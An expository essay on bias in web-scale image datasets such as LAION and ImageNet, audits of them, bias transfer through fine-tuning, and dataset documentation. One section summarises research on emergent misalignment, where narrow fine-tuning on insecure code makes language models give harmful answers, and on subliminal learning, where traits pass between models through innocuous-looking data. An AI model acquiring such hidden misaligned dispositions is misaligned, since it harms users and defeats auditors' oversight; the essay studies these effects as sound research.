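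Both the measured level of hateful content and its rise in the larger dataset depend on the detector. One caption was a headline claiming that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, and the detector rated it 90% likely to be hateful. Readers would disagree about whether it is hateful or ordinary politics. Birhane and colleagues know of no research on how the detector handles varieties of English, and they ask others to repeat the work with different tools. The rise is more reliable than the level because the same errors affect both datasets, unless the larger one has more political headlines.

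It is also unclear whether the larger dataset was dirtier because of its size. The lower CLIP threshold let in worse matches, and the search for more pairs may have reached worse parts of the web. Birhane and colleagues mention both as possible causes. Their finding that this dataset was dirtier than its smaller predecessor refutes the hope that problems will average out with scale, but it does not show that larger datasets are dirtier in general.

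LAION's safety tags came from a program that analyzed only the images. After Birhane and colleagues removed the images it scored as unsafe, about 0.24% of the remaining captions were still likely to be hateful. Some described sexual violence against women, although the pictures they accompanied were inoffensive. A developer who relies on the tags to filter the dataset could therefore keep most of the hateful text.

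*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), an earlier version of the work, tested whether models learn any of this. It gave CLIP-style models 597 photographs of faces and eight labels to choose from, including "human being" and "criminal". With the larger LAION dataset, the average score for "criminal" on Black men's faces rose from 0.22 to 0.65. Accuracy on the 1,000 ImageNet categories also improved by 1.5 percentage points, so someone checking only that declared task would have judged the new model better.

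*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) audited 14 models. According to its abstract, training the larger models on 2 billion image-text pairs instead of 400 million raised the probability of labelling a Black man a criminal by 65%, and a Latino man by 69%. In the smaller models, the same change lowered these probabilities by 20% and 47% respectively. Neither the extra data nor the slight rise in hateful captions can therefore be the whole explanation. The test also made the models choose from a short list of labels that no sensible user would apply to faces. The results are evidence that a model can hold a damaging association that its benchmark scores don't reveal, but much weaker evidence about which captions caused it.

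The most serious discovery was that LAION-5B contained links to images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023, after outside investigators reported the links. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) describes it as one of the most widely used datasets of its kind until then. Schuhmann and colleagues had tried to filter out illegal content with CLIP, but the filter missed some. In 2024 LAION issued a new version without the links that child protection organisations had identified, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. Longpre and colleagues note that methods for making a trained model forget particular data are unreliable.

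### Research purposes and released products

Schuhmann and colleagues call LAION-5B unfinished, recommend that it "only be used for academic research purposes in its current form", and advise against using it in deployed systems without a careful study of the resulting models' biases. In the same paper, they also list Stable Diffusion, a publicly available image generator trained on subsets of LAION-5B, among the dataset's successes. They thank Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, for financial support.

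The two passages don't strictly contradict, since the advice allows deployment after careful investigation, and releasing a model can be part of research. But LAION's makers knew about the reuse when they declared the scope, and they did little to enforce that scope. They released LAION-400M under a licence with few restrictions on use. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe argued in 2021 that a non-commercial, research-only licence would have been better, but doubted that even this would be enough, because it does nothing for the rights of the people in the pictures.

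Hateful captions are in scope for an image generator. It learns from captions how to depict words, so a caption that links a group of people to violence is relevant to its main task. The same caption would be out of scope for the plant app. The audits of LAION therefore concern out-of-scope bias only for some of the systems built on it, whereas the slurs in Tiny Images were out of scope from the beginning.

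### The people in the pictures

Prabhu and Birhane begin their case against these datasets with informed consent, the principle that researchers may not use people as subjects without their agreement. They list six groups of large image datasets, including Tiny Images and ImageNet, and give the number of consensual images in each as zero. They argue that a Creative Commons licence does not solve this, because it covers who may copy a photograph, not whether the person in it agreed to anything. On this argument, what a model later does makes no difference. The woman photographed up her skirt has a complaint against whoever copied and distributed the picture, even if a program trained on it only ever recognises miniskirts.

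The objection about consent seems right, but it would apply equally to a flattering portrait under an accurate label, so it isn't a complaint about bias. Prabhu and Birhane write that their concern is with the lack of consent and not with the category. The lack of consent therefore can't explain what is particularly wrong with labelling someone's picture with a slur, which is that it insults them.

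The claim that people are wronged regardless of the model is strongest for the non-consensual sexual images, strong for slurs on identifiable faces, and weak for an offensive word attached to a picture of a plant. A sceptic could object that an insult needs an audience, since almost nobody opens a table of 79 million thumbnails and the people in them will never find out. This objection has some force for a label that no person ever reads. But the victims' ignorance would be a poor defence of the voyeuristic pictures, and it is not much better as a defence of offensive labels, especially since Tiny Images had a public display that let visitors browse the pictures by label.

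The makers of Tiny Images and ImageNet used labelling procedures that attached slurs to pictures of people, whereas LAION copied captions that were already on web pages. Copying can still do harm, because it puts material from an obscure page into a collection that anyone can search, and people who delete a picture from their website may not know that researchers have kept it. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe object that LAION left the removal of such pictures to the dataset's users. But the main responsibility for an abusive caption lies with the person who wrote it, which is not so for a label that the dataset's makers assigned.

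### Whether reuse defeats a declared scope

The second argument is that a declared scope offers little protection because people ignore it. The audits contain many examples. ImageNet's person categories drew little attention in a dataset for object recognition until the artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford built ImageNet Roulette, which applied those categories to photographs that visitors uploaded of themselves. An intermediate product can be reused even more widely than a dataset. LAION built a model to predict how attractive an image would be to people, and used it to select pictures for its "aesthetic" subset. According to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, others have since used the model to select internal company datasets and to judge the output of image generators.

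Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe write that researchers used to collect a dataset for one task, and the harm it did mostly stayed within that task. Now, they write, researchers pretrain general models on whatever they find on the web. If researchers don't know the eventual task when they gather the data, a statement of purpose can't replace checking the contents.

However, which biases carry over when people reuse a dataset depends on which part they reuse. CIFAR-10 took pictures from Tiny Images without its labels, and ImageNet's 1,000-category subset left out nearly all of the person categories. A developer who ignores a clear warning also bears much of the blame for the resulting harm. *DataComp* (2023), which presents CommonPool, a web dataset of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, does not condone using it for any decision about people. A company that screened job applicants with a model trained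 on CommonPool would be ignoring that warning.

A declared scope fails as a safeguard when a dataset is reused outside it, but it can still help assign responsibility, though only if the warning describes the problem. LAION's makers said that their data contained harmful material and supplied tags for finding some of it. The makers of Tiny Images could not have warned anyone about the slurs, because they had not read their own list of categories.

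### The makers' defence of openness

The best reply to the auditors is that they could do their work only because someone had published the data. Schuhmann and colleagues point out that the companies behind the leading image models kept their datasets private, so outsiders could test the models but could not trace a fault to its source. They say they tagged offensive material instead of deleting it so that others could study how to clean such collections. They improved the tags after the 2021 audit, and they also released the search tool that the auditors had used to examine their data.

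Birhane and colleagues commend LAION for giving outsiders a first look at datasets of this size, and *Into the LAION's Den* calls access to the data essential for audits. Some evidence suggests that the undisclosed dataset used to train OpenAI's model, which was of similar size, was at least as bad as LAION-400M. In the test with 597 faces, OpenAI's model gave people offensive labels slightly more often than the model trained on LAION-400M.

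A dataset can be opened to auditors without letting companies build products with it, at least on paper. Openness also leaves the auditing to volunteers. LAION estimated that $5,000 would pay for another billion image-text pairs, while the 2023 auditors needed 6.2 terabytes of storage just to download the English part of LAION-5B and had the resources to check only about half a percent of its captions. The 2021 auditors reported nausea and headaches from looking at the images, and had to work away from their offices so that colleagues wouldn't see them.

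Audits have nevertheless continued and become more specialised. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes the people in all of LAION-400M, not just a sample, so that researchers can compare the data with what models learn from it. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) examines the balance of ages, genders, races and facial expressions, a question of representation rather than abuse. Two audits of CommonPool cover consent and privacy. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) studies how the owners of images and websites signal that they do not want their material used. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) explains that CommonPool, like LAION, consists of links, so each new user has to download the images from the web. An image that its owner has taken down will be missing from new copies but remain in old ones.

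These audits all examine datasets that their makers chose to publish. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* observes that developers have become cautious about disclosing their training data, and that it is now hard to tell how far current image generators rely on LAION. A developer who saw what happened to Tiny Images and LAION could reasonably conclude that keeping a dataset private avoids the trouble that publishing it invites. Outsiders then cannot tell whether the private data are any cleaner than the published datasets.

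## Experiments on whether a bias carries over to a new task

Many developers download a pretrained model without ever seeing its training data, then fine-tune it on a small dataset of their own, which they can check. If fine-tuning erased the biases learned in pretraining, the slurs in the plant app's pretraining captions would still insult people, but they could not affect what the app tells a hiker. Researchers call it bias transfer when a bias from pretraining persists after fine-tuning for another task. Their experiments mostly use visual patterns and gender stereotypes. Nobody seems to have traced the effect of slurs in captions on a model fine-tuned for an unrelated task, so applying the results to the plant app takes some guesswork.

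### How a bias can survive fine-tuning

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, start with logistic regression, a model simple enough to work out by hand. It describes each input as a list of numbers, called features, and has a weight for each feature. The model multiplies the features $x$ by the weights $w$, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability of "yes" with the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. During training, each example changes the weights by a small step:

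$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\bigl(\sigma(w\cdot x) - y\bigr)\,x.$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the right answer is yes and 0 if it is no, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The part in brackets is a single number, the model's error on the example, so each step is a multiple of the example. A feature that is 0 in the example therefore keeps its old weight.

Suppose pretraining produced the weights (2, 3), and the second feature is 0 in all the fine-tuning data. The first fine-tuning example is (1, 0), the right answer is "no", and $\eta$ is 0.5. The model gives "yes" a probability of σ(2), or about 0.88, so the first weight falls by 0.44 to 1.56. The second weight changes by 0.5 × 0.88 × 0 = 0, and it stays at 3 however many such examples follow. If a later input has a second feature of 1, that feature multiplies the odds of "yes" by $e^3$, or about 20, which turns even odds into a 95% chance of "yes".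 A test on data like the fine-tuning data would not reveal this, because the second feature is 0 there too.

The argument also applies to combinations of features. When there are fewer fine-tuning examples than features, which is common, at least one combination never varies in the fine-tuning data, and the model keeps the weight it learned for that combination before fine-tuning.

Real networks stack many layers of such sums, and developers usually replace the last layer because the new task has different answers. The plant app therefore can't call anyone a slur, since its last layer contains only the names of species. But the way the earlier layers turn a picture into features can survive. If those layers respond strongly to something that the fine-tuning pictures never contain, the new last layer can't learn to ignore it. However, many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight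 slightly at each step and would slowly reduce the 3. A bias can therefore survive, but we can't tell from this argument how often it does.

### Yellow squares, dogs and tennis balls

Salman and colleagues first planted a bias by adding a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet's 1,000-category subset. They trained a network on the modified dataset, then fine-tuned it on other datasets that contained no squares. Finally, they added the square to test pictures and measured how often this made the network misclassify a picture it had classified correctly without the square.

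When they retrained only the last layer, networks that had seen the squares in pretraining made more of these errors than networks that had not, whatever the new task. The effect was weaker when they retrained all the layers. It may also depend on the kind of network. In a further test with all layers retrained, every other design they tried seemed more robust than the one used in the main experiments.

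The bias carried over even when only a small share of the pictures were marked with a yellow square. Adding more squares made the pretrained network more sensitive to them, but the fine-tuned network showed no such trend. The rarity of slurs in a dataset is therefore not very reassuring, although an identical yellow square is much easier for a network to learn than anything the pictures labelled with a slur might have in common.

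In two more experiments, the researchers selected pictures to exaggerate biases that can occur in ordinary photographs. In the first, they trained a network to tell dogs from cats using pictures from MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. People appeared with the dogs but never with the cats. The researchers then fine-tuned the network on 485 new pictures of each animal, none of which showed a person. The presence of people still pushed the network towards "dog", whether the researchers had retrained one layer or all of them.

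The other experiment used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The network learned to tell old faces from young ones on data in which 80% of the old faces were men and 80% of the young faces were women. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 10,000 women's faces, half old and half young, but it remained more likely to classify men as old. Adding men to the fine-tuning data, still balanced by age, did not remove the bias. Networks first trained on the biased data remained more sensitive to gender than those first trained on balanced data, even when the new data contained equal numbers of men and women and the researchers retrained all the layers.

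The experiment most relevant to out-of-scope bias tested associations that networks learn from ImageNet without researchers planting or exaggerating anything. Networks trained on ImageNet learn to associate yellow circles with its tennis ball category and wire patterns with its chain-link fence category. CIFAR-10, one of the small datasets derived from Tiny Images, has neither category. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet network on CIFAR-10 and laid a yellow circle or a chain-link pattern over the test pictures. The network's predictions shifted heavily towards particular categories, again with either way of fine-tuning, while a network trained on CIFAR-10 alone was hardly affected. The researchers got similar results when they laid the fence pattern over pictures from a dataset of 102 kinds of flowers.

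The plant app could face nearly the same situation. Fences have nothing to do with naming flowers, and a test with unobstructed flowers would reveal no problem, but a hiker may well photograph a flower through a fence. If the fence changes the answer, the bias harms the declared task, and it seemed out of scope only because nobody had tested photographs with fences. The patterns in the experiment were artificial overlays, so it doesn't show how often real photographs would cause errors, and it didn't test bias involving social groups. The corresponding worry about the captions is that a person at the edge of a plant photograph might change the answer, and that the change might depend on the person's appearance.

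### Correcting an inherited bias

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more optimistic. They deliberately started with a biased network, trained to tell men from women, and compared it with three trained to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They fine-tuned each network to detect 11 other attributes in CelebA, using 1,024 pictures and retraining all the layers. For each attribute, they compared how often the network wrongly reported it in women and in men. The gap was larger with the gender-trained network for only four of the 11 attributes: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes.

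A bias was more likely to carry over if the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data, or if it was harder to see than gender. More fine-tuning data reduced the carry-over. The choice of starting network stopped making a difference after about 512 pictures for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

Wang and Russakovsky then tried to remove such biases by changing the mix of fine-tuning pictures. In one test, women made up only 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. A popular pretrained model, fine-tuned on data with the same imbalance, wrongly detected bags more often in men than in women, by 46 percentage points. Raising the women's share in the fine-tuning data to 30% cut the gap to 27 points without reducing accuracy. At 40%, the gap was 5 points, and accuracy fell slightly, from 0.88 to 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.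 Developers who can't collect more pictures can give the existing ones different weights, but this worked less well, leaving a gap of 17 points at the 40% setting.

Modest changes to the fine-tuning data also helped with underrepresentation. A network pretrained on ImageNet had 8.4% accuracy on household objects from around the world when 10% of its 128 fine-tuning pictures came from a geographically diverse collection, and 21.7% when 20% did. A network pretrained on more diverse pictures reached only 13.1% with the 10% mix.

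Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze most of the network. This can't be the whole explanation, since the biases involving people, age and fences persisted even when Salman and colleagues retrained the whole network. The two teams also used different standards. Salman and colleagues counted any extra sensitivity to gender as transfer, whereas Wang and Russakovsky looked for a mix of data that made the gap small without losing much accuracy. A correction can meet the second standard and still leave some extra sensitivity to gender.

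The two-weight model helps reconcile the results. Suppose the developer adds fine-tuning examples whose second feature is 1, half with the answer "yes" and half with "no". When that feature's weight is 3, an example (0, 1) with the answer "no" lowers the weight by 0.48, while the same example with "yes" raises it by only 0.02. The weight therefore falls until the feature no longer favours either answer. Salman and colleagues did much the same with the yellow squares, scattering them evenly over the categories in the fine-tuning data. The bias disappeared when they retrained all the layers, but some of it remained when they froze the earlier layers.

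To do this, a developer has to know which feature to vary. Salman and colleagues knew about the squares because they had planted them, and Wang and Russakovsky had a gender label for every face. The plant company could photograph flowers behind fences, or next to people of many backgrounds, but it would first have to suspect that fences or people mattered. Collecting more data may not be enough. It worked for earrings and eye bags because CelebA has many pictures of both men and women, but another 10,000 pictures of flowers with nobody in them would contain no information about people.

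Developers are therefore better off when the makers of a pretrained model disclose its training data. Wang and Russakovsky are confident in fine-tuning, but they still ask those makers to document their data and any known biases. Their study excludes stereotypes and sexual content, and they consider pretraining on such content harmful regardless of its later effects. Their results therefore can't be used to excuse the material that the audits found in ImageNet and LAION.

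A model can also remain available after its dataset no longer is. *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (Ranjit, Ray and colleagues, 2023) compared how closely six pretrained models associated pictures of men and women with objects such as cars and surfboards, before and after fine-tuning. It reports that supervised models trained on datasets such as the full ImageNet (21,000 categories) kept more of their original associations than models trained without labels. Only one of the six had used the full ImageNet, so it is hard to tell whether the difference came from the labels or the amount of data. That model was still publicly available, though the original dataset might not have been.

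### Language models and the word "gay"

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested bias transfer with RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on text that includes Wikipedia. They fine-tuned it to guess people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies and to detect toxic remarks in nearly 130,000 comments by Wikipedia editors.

In the occupation task, the model was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon when the biography used "he" as when it used "she". Reducing the gender bias in the pretrained model barely changed this. A model with no pretraining ended up with much the same disparities, so training on the biographies alone was enough to produce them. In a statistical analysis of both tasks, the fine-tuning data explained far more of the final bias than the pretrained model did.

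But another experiment in the same paper suggests that a developer can't always rely on clean fine-tuning data to prevent bias. Steed and colleagues removed every comment that mentioned certain identity terms, such as "gay", from the toxicity data. A model without pretraining then lost its original pattern of bias against those terms, but RoBERTa largely kept its pattern and rated the single word "gay" as toxic. Steed and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa had learned the association from insults on the web.

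The fine-tuning data no longer contained any examples of the word, even harmless ones, so nothing in them could correct what the model had already learned about it. The two-weight model would predict this result. The result also shows that deleting sensitive words is a risky way to make fine-tuning data safe. This experiment is the closest of the group to the case of the slurs, because it involves hostile language from pretraining that is absent from the later data. However, a toxicity detector takes words as input, whereas the plant app takes only pictures.

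Knowing about a bias did not always make it possible to correct. When Steed and colleagues balanced the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies within each occupation, the disparities hardly changed. They had already deleted the pronouns, so the model must have been relying on other differences in how people write about men and women. Changing the mix worked for Wang and Russakovsky's face images, but a developer working with text may need to know how a bias is expressed as well as whom it affects.

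### Larger language models and vision-language models

Most people who adapt a large language model today do so by writing instructions, without changing its weights. In the Apple study *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested whether biases survive this kind of adaptation. They gave four models sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, and asked which person the pronoun meant. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often the model chose that occupation when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she". These scores correlated at 0.94 or more with the same models' scores when they simply continued a text.

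Instructions leave a model's weights unchanged, so it would be surprising if they erased a bias. The comparison with instruction tuning, a kind of fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests, is more informative because tuning does change the weights. In the two models that Sivakumar and colleagues could compare before and after instruction tuning, the scores correlated at 0.98 or more. A high correlation means only that the same occupations are biased in the same direction, and the size of the bias can still change. In the largest Llama model, prompting cut the average bias from 22% to 10%, although the correlation remained at least 0.94. Sivakumar and colleagues make no claim about causes.

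One crude remedy was to tell the model the opposite of each stereotype, for example that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. This reversed the pattern in three of the models, but not in Falcon. The remedy also required someone to list the stereotypes first.

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tracked social biases across more than 780 copies of language models saved during training. They compared the probabilities that the models assigned to paired sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". In one model, the preference for stereotypes formed within the first 7% of pretraining and stayed fairly stable, even through the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant. The preference was stronger for stereotypes whose words often appeared together in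 the training text. The later stages changed some biases, with stereotyping by profession rising by 14% in one small model and falling by 9% in another.

Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers have to tackle bias during pretraining. This goes further than their evidence, because the later training they studied was not designed to remove these particular biases, and none of their models was larger than 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They do show that ordinary later training does not reliably remove bias learned in pretraining. Removing a suspect source from the pretraining data is not reliable either. Leaving out Reddit reduced gender bias on both of their tests, but it reduced racial bias on one and increased it on the other.

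Results were different for vision-language models, which connect pictures with text. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) took ten versions of CLIP, the kind of model that LAION used to select its pictures, that were similarly accurate but differed in bias. The researchers attached each version to the same language model, trained only a small network connecting the two, and tested the finished systems on describing pictures and answering questions about them. None of the 28 correlations they calculated between the bias of the original CLIP and the bias of the finished system was statistically significant.

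Ramos and colleagues attribute this to every CLIP having to adapt to the same frozen language model. After this training, the ten systems represented pictures in almost the same way, with average similarity rising from 0.940 to 0.994, and they had similar biases too. The conclusion that the original bias is largely irrelevant is too strong, because with only ten models a correlation has to be about 0.65 to be significant, and the largest they found was 0.61. A bias common to all ten versions would also not show up in a correlation, however much harm it did.

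They also found that the CLIP version with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest gender bias on pictures with guitars. A developer who certifies a model as unbiased after checking it on one set of pictures may therefore know little about its behaviour on another.

Using such models without further training leaves their bias in place. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) studies this case and finds that biases in the model carry over into the pictures it retrieves. The method of fine-tuning can also affect bias. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) compares two ways of adapting the same model to match people to jobs. Training it to imitate another model increased gender and stereotype bias on two benchmarks, while training it to give yes-or-no judgements made no detectable difference.

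### Narrow data with broad effects

All these experiments test what remains of pretraining after fine-tuning. Two other lines of research have found that the fine-tuning data itself can change a model's behaviour in areas that seem unrelated to that data.

In the first experiment, on emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on answers containing code with security holes, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The models then gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to code. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as teaching material. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the teaching version contained almost the same text, so the implied intention must have made the difference.

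The same paper traces the effect to a pattern of internal activity that the model had before fine-tuning. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model that had never seen the insecure code raised them to as much as 45.4%. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents from a pretraining dataset for the origin of similar patterns and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those stories did not reliably make a model misbehave, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on them did.

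What a model learns from villains in stories may lie unused until training on an apparently unrelated dataset brings it out. Such villains would not usually be called a bias in the data, and a developer of coding tools would have no reason to look for them. This weakens the assumption that training material unrelated to the task cannot affect the product. It is not evidence about slurs, though, because emergent misalignment is a general turn towards harmful conduct, whereas a social bias is a skewed treatment of particular groups. The experiments also used language models that can answer any question, and a plant app that can only name species can go wrong in far fewer ways.

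The second is subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that never mention it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the usual experiment, which Cloud and colleagues devised. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it write sequences of numbers. They filter out anything that refers to cats and fine-tune a "student" model on about 10,000 of the remaining examples. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favourite animal?" Students sometimes pick up the preference, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) quotes one reply: "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

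Researchers disagree about when this happens. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must start from the same initial weights, and notes that shuffling the numbers destroys the effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. The more recent *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) contradicts both, reporting the effect without LoRA and between models that differ in their initial weights, training data, size or design.

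A fondness for cats is harmless, and these experiments do not show that racism or sexism spreads in the same way. The trait also comes from an instruction to the teacher, not from prejudice in human writing. But if a social bias did spread this way, an auditor could not find it by reading the data, as they might find a slur in a list of captions, because the sequences contain only numbers. A developer who fine-tunes on text written by another model would need to know which model wrote it and what instructions that model had been given.

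## What datasheets and model cards ask for, and what they contain in practice

Most developers depend on a pretrained model's documentation to learn which biases it may have inherited. The best-known formats are datasheets for datasets and model cards for trained models. A third format, the data card, is a set of short summaries of a dataset, arranged so that readers with different levels of expertise can find what they need. Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) developed it in *Data Cards* by writing 22 cards with 12 teams at a large technology company.

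### Questions that bring out a bias and questions that let it pass

Suppose the laboratory that produced the plant app's pretraining data fills in a datasheet and a data card, and the company that makes the app fills in a model card. The table shows which fields would reveal the slurs in the captions.

| Document | Field | Would it bring out the slurs? |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Purpose of the dataset | No |
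| Datasheet | Errors, noise and redundancies | Probably not, because a correctly copied slur is not an error |
| Datasheet | Content that might offend if viewed directly | Yes, if the makers have looked |
| Datasheet | Groups of people, and sensitive data about them | Perhaps, if the makers accept that the dataset relates to people |
| Datasheet | Consent of the people in the data | No, though it covers another wrong to them |
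| Datasheet | Anything that might affect future uses | Yes, if the makers think beyond their own use |
| Model card | Intended and out-of-scope uses | No |
| Model card | Factors that affect performance, and test results | No |
| Model card | Training data | Perhaps, but developers may keep this field short |
| Model card | Ethical considerations | Perhaps, since the prompts are very general |
| Data card | Known correlations, biases and skews | Yes, if the makers know about them |
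| Data card | Typical and unusual examples | Only if the makers pick a revealing example |

The datasheet has the most direct question. Gebru and colleagues ask whether the data, if viewed directly, "might be offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety". The question does not mention the task, so a slur counts even if no model ever uses it. The next question is whether the dataset relates to people, and makers who answer no may skip the remaining questions about its contents, including those on groups of people and sensitive data. The maker of a dataset like ImageNet's 1,000-category subset might well answer no, because almost none of its categories are people, and could then skip those questions even though people appear in many of its pictures.

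A later question is whether anything about a dataset's composition might affect future uses, for example by leading to stereotyping. To answer it, the laboratory would have to consider that a company might use its captions to describe photographs to blind people. Another question is whether the makers saved the raw data, partly to support unplanned uses. For the Boston housing data, an honest answer would have revealed that the circulated table contains the race variable B but not the share of Black residents from which B was calculated.

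Datasheets are weaker at disclosing patterns that nobody would find offensive, such as the association between wire patterns and chain-link fences that networks learn from ImageNet. This association belongs under future uses, but the dataset's creators can report it only if they already know about it.

Model cards mostly concern performance. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to list factors that might change a model's accuracy, such as lighting or a person's skin type, and to report test results broken down by those factors. The plant company could answer fully, with error rates for Oregon and Florida, without examining the file of captions. Information about the slurs belongs in the field for training data, but Mitchell and colleagues accept that a developer may be unable to complete it, for example because the data are proprietary. In that case, they ask for basic figures on the groups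 in the data and any other details that could help readers identify biases the model may have learned. They also suggest attaching a datasheet, which would provide much of the missing information if one existed.

The data card's template covers 31 themes. One is any known pattern in the data, including correlations, biases and skews. This is the broadest question in the three documents because it isn't limited to offensive content or a particular use. Pushkarna and colleagues also suggest asking, for each human attribute in a dataset, whether the makers collected it intentionally or a user could only infer it. Out-of-scope biases are often things nobody meant to collect, so this question comes close to asking about them.

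General questions can still miss what matters in a particular field. In *Healthsheet*, Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues (2022) interviewed 21 experts, adapted the datasheet for medical data, and tried the new version on three public datasets. The experts wanted to know who had been eligible for a study and how the labels defined an illness. For example, the most common disability scale for multiple sclerosis goes back to men the US Army treated in hospital during the Second World War. A datasheet could describe every score on that scale correctly without mentioning this. One interviewee added that much of the data was a by-product of treating patients, and that nobody had recorded the accompanying details for research.

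### A smile detector and CLIP

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the model card with a smile detector they trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces that researchers also used to study bias transfer. CelebA has 40 labels for each face, including one for whether the face is attractive. That label reflects the taste of whoever applied it and has nothing to do with detecting smiles.

The card is thorough about the declared task. It lists suitable uses, such as adding cartoon smiles to photographs, and rules out judging people's emotions. It also breaks down errors by age and gender. When the program detects a smile on an older man, for instance, it is wrong much more often than for other groups. The card warns that the developers could not test for race or skin type because the data lack those labels.

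The "attractive" label appears nowhere on the card. The training data entry gives only the dataset's name and the part the developers used. The ethical considerations section states that the faces and labels are those of public figures, and that "No new information is inferred or annotated." This is true of the smile project, but it does not describe the information already in the dataset.

The omission is defensible for the smile detector itself, because it learns only from the smile labels. It is harder to defend to a celebrity whom the dataset labels unattractive, or to a developer who reads the card, downloads CelebA and trains on every label.

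According to the card, the developers first pretrained the model to recognise faces, but the card lists no separate data for this stage. If they used a different dataset, a bias in it could have survived fine-tuning, and readers would not know which dataset to check.

OpenAI's 2021 card for CLIP discloses much more about bias. OpenAI gave the model photographs of faces and offered it crime-related and animal labels as possible descriptions. The card reports significant disparities by race and gender that depend on the choice of labels. It also states that the training data, mostly from the web, over-represent people in richer countries and younger, male users.

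OpenAI intended CLIP for research, and its model card put every deployed use, commercial or not, out of scope. The card still reported biases, which shows that a developer can do so before there is a declared use in which they matter. It gave less information about the training data, which OpenAI did not release, so outsiders could not read the captions.

People deployed CLIP despite the model card's statement of scope. LAION used it to select billions of image-text pairs, and the first versions of Stable Diffusion used its text encoder to interpret users' prompts. The card's bias results were still useful because they were relevant to these new uses. Someone planning to use CLIP to match captions with faces could learn from the card that the model was more likely to match some groups than others with words for criminals.

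### What outsiders can find

Gebru and colleagues tried out their questions on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 news photographs for research on face recognition. They had not made the dataset, so they pieced together answers from published sources. Their datasheet gives demographic figures that were not available when the dataset came out: 77.5% of the people are men, 83.5% are white, and fewer than 2% are 20 or younger. These figures would help a researcher who wanted to test a program on women or children.

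Other answers are poor, although the people who wrote them had also devised the questions. The datasheet describes "minimal risk" of harm to people from future uses of the data, because the photographs were already public. But a program trained on public photographs can still work badly for women, and the datasheet's own figures suggest why. The question about sensitive data gives race and religion as examples, and the answer is that the dataset contains nothing confidential. This does not address the question, because a news photograph can reveal a person's race without being confidential.

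A more productive example is BookCorpus, a collection of self-published books used to train several well-known language models. Its makers published no datasheet, so Bandy and Vincent wrote one in 2021. They found that only 7,185 of its 11,038 books were distinct, that romance was heavily over-represented, and that many books carried copyright notices that the dataset probably violated. Rostamzadeh and colleagues cite the duplicates and skewed genres as evidence of how much a datasheet can uncover, and note that thousands of duplicate records in a medical dataset could endanger patients.

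Bandy and Vincent could find all of this by asking how many items the dataset contained, whether any were redundant, and where they came from, without having a particular product in mind. A dataset maker who considered only one use might never have counted the romance books, but a developer training a chatbot on the dataset would want to know about them.

Outsiders can do this only if they can get the data, and even then they can't answer some questions. In the datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, for example, the answer to whether anyone had reviewed the project's ethics is "Unknown".

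### What people write on the cards

Most datasets on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models and data, had no useful documentation there in March 2023. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 24,065 datasets on the site at that time. It found that 14,011 had a dataset card, the page that describes a dataset, but 6,578 of the cards were empty. The 7,433 datasets with non-empty cards accounted for 95% of all downloads, so a typical download did come with some documentation.

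The site suggests five sections for a card. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86.0% had completed all five, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. Yang and colleagues counted a section as complete if it had any content, so these figures overstate how thorough the cards are. They also do not show that good cards attract users, because the makers of a popular dataset may have more time, or its users may ask for more information.

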